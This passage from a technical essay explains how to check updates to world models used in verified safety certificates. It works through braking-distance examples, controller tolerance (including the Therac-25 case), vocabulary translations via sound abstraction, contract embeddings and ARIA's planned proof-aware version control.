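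It is less clear what the system should do after the fallback. Fulton and colleagues think it should work out why its predictions were wrong, build a corrected model and derive a new controller with a new proof. They report encouraging results from early experiments, which they call exploratory, with a system that learned the effects of its own actions. The correction may itself narrow what the model allows, and if so it needs evidence like any other narrowing.

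Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes to make such checking continuous through online abstraction calibration. The agent estimates how far its world model can be wrong in each part of its environment and updates the estimates as data arrive. The verifier uses these estimates to decide how far ahead the agent may plan and where its certificates apply. In Delgrange's example, a warehouse delivery robot that has learned mainly from the central corridor finds a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has rarely been there and has never met the forklifts that use it. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has better data.

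This is the right default, because the model should be wide where there are no data. A learned model that gives its best guess everywhere is narrow there instead. Delgrange also wants agents to accept a new policy only if they can certify an improvement under every model consistent with the data, much as Fulton and Platzer require an action to be safe in every remaining candidate model. An improvement on an unsafe policy may still be unsafe, so the agent would need a separate safety requirement.

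This is still a research agenda, and Delgrange acknowledges its gaps. Current estimates of model error are conservative, and they often assume that the data keep coming from the same situations, which stops being true once the agent changes its policy. The methods that certify improvements under all plausible models need a lot of data and don't scale to general environments. In the warehouse, someone also has to collect the data about the shortcut, and if the robot does it, it will encounter the forklifts before it has a certificate.

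## Checking an update that adds some behaviours and removes others

Suppose the colleague now thinks that the sensor used for the original brake range read 1 m/s² too low, and proposes moving the range from [4, 8] to [5, 9]. Neither range contains the other, so the update neither widens nor narrows the model. Such updates are common, since a correction or a new set of measurements tends to shift a model.

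### Splitting an update in two

Engineers can treat any update from *M* to *M*′ as a widening followed by a narrowing:

*M* → *M* ∪ *M*′ → *M*′.

If *M* covers reality, the widening needs no evidence. The narrowing then removes the behaviours that are in *M* but not in *M*′, written *M* \ *M*′. It is sound exactly when none of these can really happen:

*R* ∩ (*M* \ *M*′) = ∅.

For the brakes, the widening changes [4, 8] to [4, 9], and the longest stopping distance stays at 12.5 m. The narrowing removes [4, 5), the values from 4 up to but not including 5, and the longest stopping distance falls to 10 m. The verifier now certifies the plan that brakes 10 m before the obstacle, with no margin. Only the removal of [4, 5) needs evidence, such as a calibration test of the sensor. Because *b* does fall to 4.5 on a wet road, a good test would show that the old readings were right.

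It is better to widen before narrowing, because the old model may have a gap. Suppose an update corrects the dry-track range [6, 8] to [4, 7.5]. Narrowing first would leave the engineers with [6, 7.5] in the meantime, which still omits the wet road. Widening first would give them [4, 8], which covers it. In general, *M* ∪ *M*′ covers reality if either model does, so it is the best model to use while people still disagree about the evidence.

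Using *M* ∪ *M*′ takes no extra proofs, because a plan is safe in it exactly when it is safe in both *M* and *M*′. The library can therefore require both certificates. During the review of [5, 9], the 13 m plan keeps running because it passes in both models. The 10 m and 12 m plans have to wait because they pass only in the new one.

### What to check in each part

| Values of *b* | Change | What the library's maintainers should do |
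|---|---|---|
| [4, 5) | removed | Demand recorded evidence that these values cannot occur |
| [5, 8] | kept | Nothing, because the old certificates cover them |
| (8, 9] | added | Re-prove each plan for these values and withdraw those that fail |

(If the plan chose the value of *b*, the additions would need the evidence.)

The added values matter for the car behind. Suppose a second car follows at 10 m/s, starts to brake one second after the first and slows at 5 m/s², so it needs 20 m to stop. If the first car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 6.25 m, and a plan that keeps a 14 m gap leaves 0.25 m between the cars. At 9 m/s² the first car stops in only 5.6 m, and the second runs into it. The plan loses its certificate when the update adds (8, 9], unless the engineers increase the gap.

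Each removal should have its own record, because different plans may depend on different evidence. The friction argument from the last section gives a lower bound of 4.2 for *b*, so it supports removing [4, 4.2). Removing [4.2, 5) depends on the claim about the sensor. The 12 m plan fails only for values below about 4.17, so it depends on the friction argument alone. If a reading of 4.6 later refutes the claim about the sensor, the maintainers can restore [4.2, 5) and withdraw the 10 m plan, while the 12 m plan stays certified. Software can find these dependencies by restoring the removed pieces, alone and in combination, and re-running the proofs.

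A plan that passes in both the old and new models does not depend on the update having removed any behaviours, so reviewers should first check the plans that pass only in the new model, especially if an automatic search found them.

US nuclear regulation treats the two directions differently. Under certain conditions, plant operators may change what their safety reports describe, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* covers this process. In a rule on reactor designs reproduced by FindLaw, changing part of a method of safety analysis counts as a "departure" unless the results are "conservative or essentially the same". A similar rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, also makes an exception for revised methods that the commission has already approved.

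That test checks only the overall result of an analysis, which isn't enough for a library with many plans. Suppose an update removes [4, 5) but adds a delay of up to half a second before the brakes take hold. The longest stop rises from 12.5 m to 15 m, so the overall result is conservative. But a plan that keeps the brake pads touching the disc avoids the delay, and the verifier would now certify it to brake at 10 m.

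### How much widening a plan tolerates

Engineers can avoid much of the work of re-proving plans by computing in advance which additions each plan tolerates. In the braking example, a plan that brakes *d* metres before the obstacle is safe for any *b* of at least 50/*d*, which is 3.85 for the 13 m plan. If an update lowers the minimum to 3.9, software can confirm that the plan is still safe by comparing 3.9 with the stored limit. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) defines a controller's tolerance in this way, as the largest set of parameter values for which the system keeps the required property.

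Many environments are easier to describe as states with transitions between them. Meira-Góes, Kang and colleagues defined tolerance for such models in *On tolerance of discrete systems with respect to transition perturbations* (2021). Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues computed every largest set of extra transitions under which a controller remains safe in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023). They considered only additions, because deleting transitions cannot break a safety proof. There can be several largest sets, since a controller may tolerate either of two additions but not both in the same run.

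Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It adds every possible transition to the environment and combines the result with the controller and the safety property.
2. It finds the combined states from which the original transitions cannot lead to a violation.
3. It picks a subset of these states and deletes every added transition that leads out of it. The controller tolerates the additions that are left.
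4. It repeats this for the other subsets and discards any result that lies inside a larger one.

The number of subsets can double with each extra state, so the method suits small models. A library often doesn't need it, because each update specifies its own additions, and checking one set of additions is ordinary verification.

One of the researchers' examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. A part called the flattener had to be in place before the machine fired an X-ray beam. A nurse chose X-ray or electron mode, pressed Enter, waited for the message "beam ready" and pressed B to fire. A verifier finds the machine safe if the nurse follows this routine. The researchers' tool reports that the machine is also safe if the nurse presses Enter repeatedly, but not if the nurse chooses electron mode, goes back with the up arrow and switches to X-ray. The nurse can then fire before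 the flattener has rotated into place. This fault caused real overdoses, and several patients died.

The older Therac-20 tolerates the same keystrokes, because its hardware blocks the beam until the flattener is in place. Both machines pass verification under the normal routine, but they differ in what they tolerate. The researchers also changed the Therac-25's software in their model so that the terminal ignores all keys between the "beam ready" message and the end of the rotation. The modified Therac-25 tolerated exactly as much as the Therac-20.

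Another way to keep the calculation manageable is to consider only physically possible deviations. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (Shih, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to list these and a conventional algorithm to test every combination of them. Even its small factory example, with one machine and a buffer that holds one part, has 101 possible extra transitions, and so 2¹⁰¹ sets of them. GPT-5.2 reduced the 101 to 18. For the Therac-25 it listed nine, which were enough for the algorithm to find the fault that involves reselecting the mode.

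However, the guarantee covers only the deviations on the list. For a communication protocol, the researchers judged 10 of GPT-5.2's suggestions and 60 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's to be physically possible, but only five of these were on both lists. GPT-5.2 therefore missed at least 55 possible deviations. The algorithm had not finished after 24 hours when given Claude's full list of 168 suggestions. Newer models may well produce better lists, but leaving a deviation off the list narrows what the world model allows, so it needs evidence like any other narrowing.

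If an update goes beyond what a plan tolerates, the engineers may still be able to prove a weaker guarantee. With *b* as low as 3, a car following the 13 m plan can hit the obstacle, but at no more than 4.7 m/s (17 km/h). The plan no longer meets the original specification, so somebody has to decide whether the weaker guarantee is acceptable.

### When the vocabulary changes

Suppose the library covers a country with cold winters, and its model has three kinds of road: dry with *b* in [6, 8], wet with *b* in [4, 6] and icy with *b* in [1, 2]. An update redefines roads as either dry or wet and keeps the ranges for both. A script that compares the entries for "dry" and "wet" finds no change, but the longest stopping distance the model allows has fallen from 50 m to 12.5 m because the update removed icy roads.

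To compare the two models, engineers need a translation *a* from the old states to the new ones. They can then use the sound-abstraction condition from Dalrymple and colleagues, *f*;*a* ≼ *a*;*g*. In the original, *f* is a step of the real system, which no computer can check, but a library can let *f* be a step of its old model and *g* a step of the new one. If each old state *x* has one translation, and we leave probabilities aside, the condition becomes

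*a*(*f*(*x*)) ⊆ *g*(*a*(*x*)).

The new model must therefore allow everything we get by taking a step in the old model and then translating the result into the new model.

Suppose the translation turns "icy" into "wet". In the old model, a car doing 10 m/s on ice brakes for one second and slows to between 8 and 9 m/s. If we translate first, the car is on a wet road and slows to between 4 and 6 m/s. The new model doesn't allow the old speeds of 8 to 9 m/s, so the check fails and shows that the update removed them. The maintainers can then demand evidence that the roads never freeze, or widen "wet" to include decelerations of 1 to 2 m/s².

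The check can miss the removal if "icy" has no translation. Dalrymple and colleagues let *a* assign each state a set of translations, and their definition as written allows that set to be empty. If the road stays icy, the left side of the condition is also empty, so the condition holds whatever the new model allows. A library should therefore also require every old state to have at least one translation.

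With that requirement, every old history has a counterpart in the new model. We can construct it backwards, starting from any translation of the last state and repeatedly using the condition to find a matching state one step earlier, until we reach the start. (Dalrymple and colleagues note that the concept is also called "reverse simulation".) The verifier has to consider every translation of the starting state, because we don't know in advance which one we will reach.

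If the old model is a sound abstraction of reality, and the new model is a sound abstraction of the old one, then the new model is also a sound abstraction of reality. When an update changes the vocabulary, checking that the new model soundly abstracts the old one requires no measurements, so passing this check is equivalent to a widening. We can use each failure to identify something the update has removed.

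Splitting a category can hide a narrowing too. Suppose an old model has one kind of road, with *b* in [4, 8], and a new one has dry roads with *b* in [6, 8] and wet roads with *b* in [4, 6]. If "road" translates to both, and a whole stop counts as one step that ends in a stopping distance, the condition holds, because every distance the old model allowed is possible on one of the two surfaces. But the verifier now certifies a plan that brakes at 10 m whenever a sensor reports a dry road, and the car crashes if the sensor reports "dry" on a road where *b* is 4.5.

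If a plan acts on a label, the conditions of Reissig and colleagues require the model to include every outcome that can occur when the sensor reports that label. The model would then have to keep the whole range [4, 8] for "dry" until the engineers have evidence about both the sensor and dry roads.

### Comparing contracts in different vocabularies

Certificates need translating too, with different translations for their assumptions and their guarantees. *Contract-Based Hierarchical Modeling and Traceability of Heterogeneous Requirements* (Naik, Pinto and Nuzzo, 2024) develops "contract embeddings" for this purpose. Its opening example is a fuel tank whose system-level contract gives the fuel level in whole metres, while the contracts for the valve and the fuel injector use exact heights and voltages. Rounding the exact height down gives the system-level value, so a level of 4 stands for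 any height of at least 4 m but less than 5 m.

When a contract is translated into the coarser vocabulary, its assumption keeps only the coarse values it covers completely, and its guarantee includes every coarse value it covers at least partly. Both changes weaken the contract, so it never guarantees more than the original. Naik and colleagues prove that checking refinement gives the same answer in either vocabulary. They also prove that one translation can serve for both assumptions and guarantees only if the two vocabularies match one to one.

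Suppose the 12 m plan has a certificate that assumes *b* is in [4.4, 8] and guarantees a stop within 11.4 m. The library then starts to record everything in whole numbers, rounded down. The values 4 and 8 now stand for [4, 5) and [8, 9), which the proof covers only in part, so the translated assumption has to drop both, leaving 5, 6 and 7. The guarantee becomes "at most 11", which means less than 12 m and is still good enough. If the assumption had kept 4, the certificate would also cover 4.1 m/s², where the car needs 12.2 m to stop.

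The world model itself needs the opposite rounding. Its range [4.4, 8] has to become the values 4 to 8, because otherwise it would omit braking that may occur. The translated certificate no longer covers that model, so the engineers have to prove the plan again, and they will fail because 4 now includes 4.1. The plan loses its certificate even though beliefs about the brakes haven't changed. Recording *b* in tenths would prevent this.

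Naik and colleagues suggest drawing translations from a library of predefined functions, so that engineers wouldn't have to invent one for each update, but people would still have to choose the right function. Rounding is a fairly safe choice because every number rounds to something, whereas a hand-written list of road surfaces can omit ice.

### What ARIA's planned version control could enforce

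The version control that ARIA plans for world models, specifications and certificates could automate many of these checks. In its 2024 call for proposals, ARIA listed "sound abstraction (behavioural containment)" among the relationships between models that could be stated and verified in the programme's language. It also asked that small changes to a model require only small changes to the certificates. In the revised thesis, Ammann describes "proof-aware writes", where the database accepts a change only if it comes with a proof.

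A library could use such writes to make authors declare everything they remove. Let *D* be the set of behaviours that the author says the update removes. The database accepts the update only with a proof that

*M* ⊆ *M*′ ∪ *D*.

If *M* covers reality, every real behaviour is then in *M*′ or in *D*, so if nothing in *D* can happen, *M*′ covers reality. The proof shows that the author's list is complete, so reviewers can concentrate on whether the evidence for it is good. In its 2025 call, ARIA also wants the system to produce counterexamples or informative error messages when a verification fails. Here, a counterexample would be a removal the author did not declare.

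| Requirement | Can the database enforce it? |
|---|---|
| The author has declared every removal | Yes, with the proof above |
| Every old state has a translation | Yes |
| Each plan's certificate holds in the new model | Yes, by checking the proof |
| Each declared removal has a record of evidence | Only that the record exists |
| The removed behaviours cannot happen | No |
| The sensor's "dry" means what the model's "dry" means | No |

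Ammann acknowledges this limit by describing stored theorems as true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms". A claim such as "*b* is never below 5" would enter the database as an axiom, and every proof that used it would still pass the checker even if *b* fell below 5 on a wet road.

An automatic gate can accept simulators that don't fully follow the intended rules. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) test a gate for simulators written by language models. It accepts a program as a world model if the program has the right form and keeps certain declared conditions true in trial runs. The gate raised accuracy on test questions by 24 percentage points compared with accepting programs blindly. But when a small, weak model wrote the programs, the gate accepted all of them even though none followed the intended rules exactly.

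A plan that passes every check in two separate branches can still fail when they are merged. Suppose one team widens the brake range to [3.9, 8], and another adds a delay of up to 0.04 seconds before the brakes take hold. The 13 m plan passes in both branches, where the longest stops are 12.8 m and 12.9 m. The merged model allows weak braking after a delay, so the longest stop becomes 13.2 m and the plan fails. Ammann wants merges to work on the structure of the models and to identify any constraint the merge violates. To catch this failure, the library would have to make each plan's certificate one of those constraints.

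Ammann also plans run-time monitoring that checks observations against the model. A reading of 4.6 m/s² would contradict the range [5, 9]. If software had a record of which plans depend on which removals, it could then withdraw the 10 m plan immediately. But each AI agent in Ammann's design works on its own copy of the database, and the copies synchronise with some delay. An agent with an old copy would still find a valid certificate for the 10 m plan, so whatever system releases plans to the car has to check the current version of the database first.
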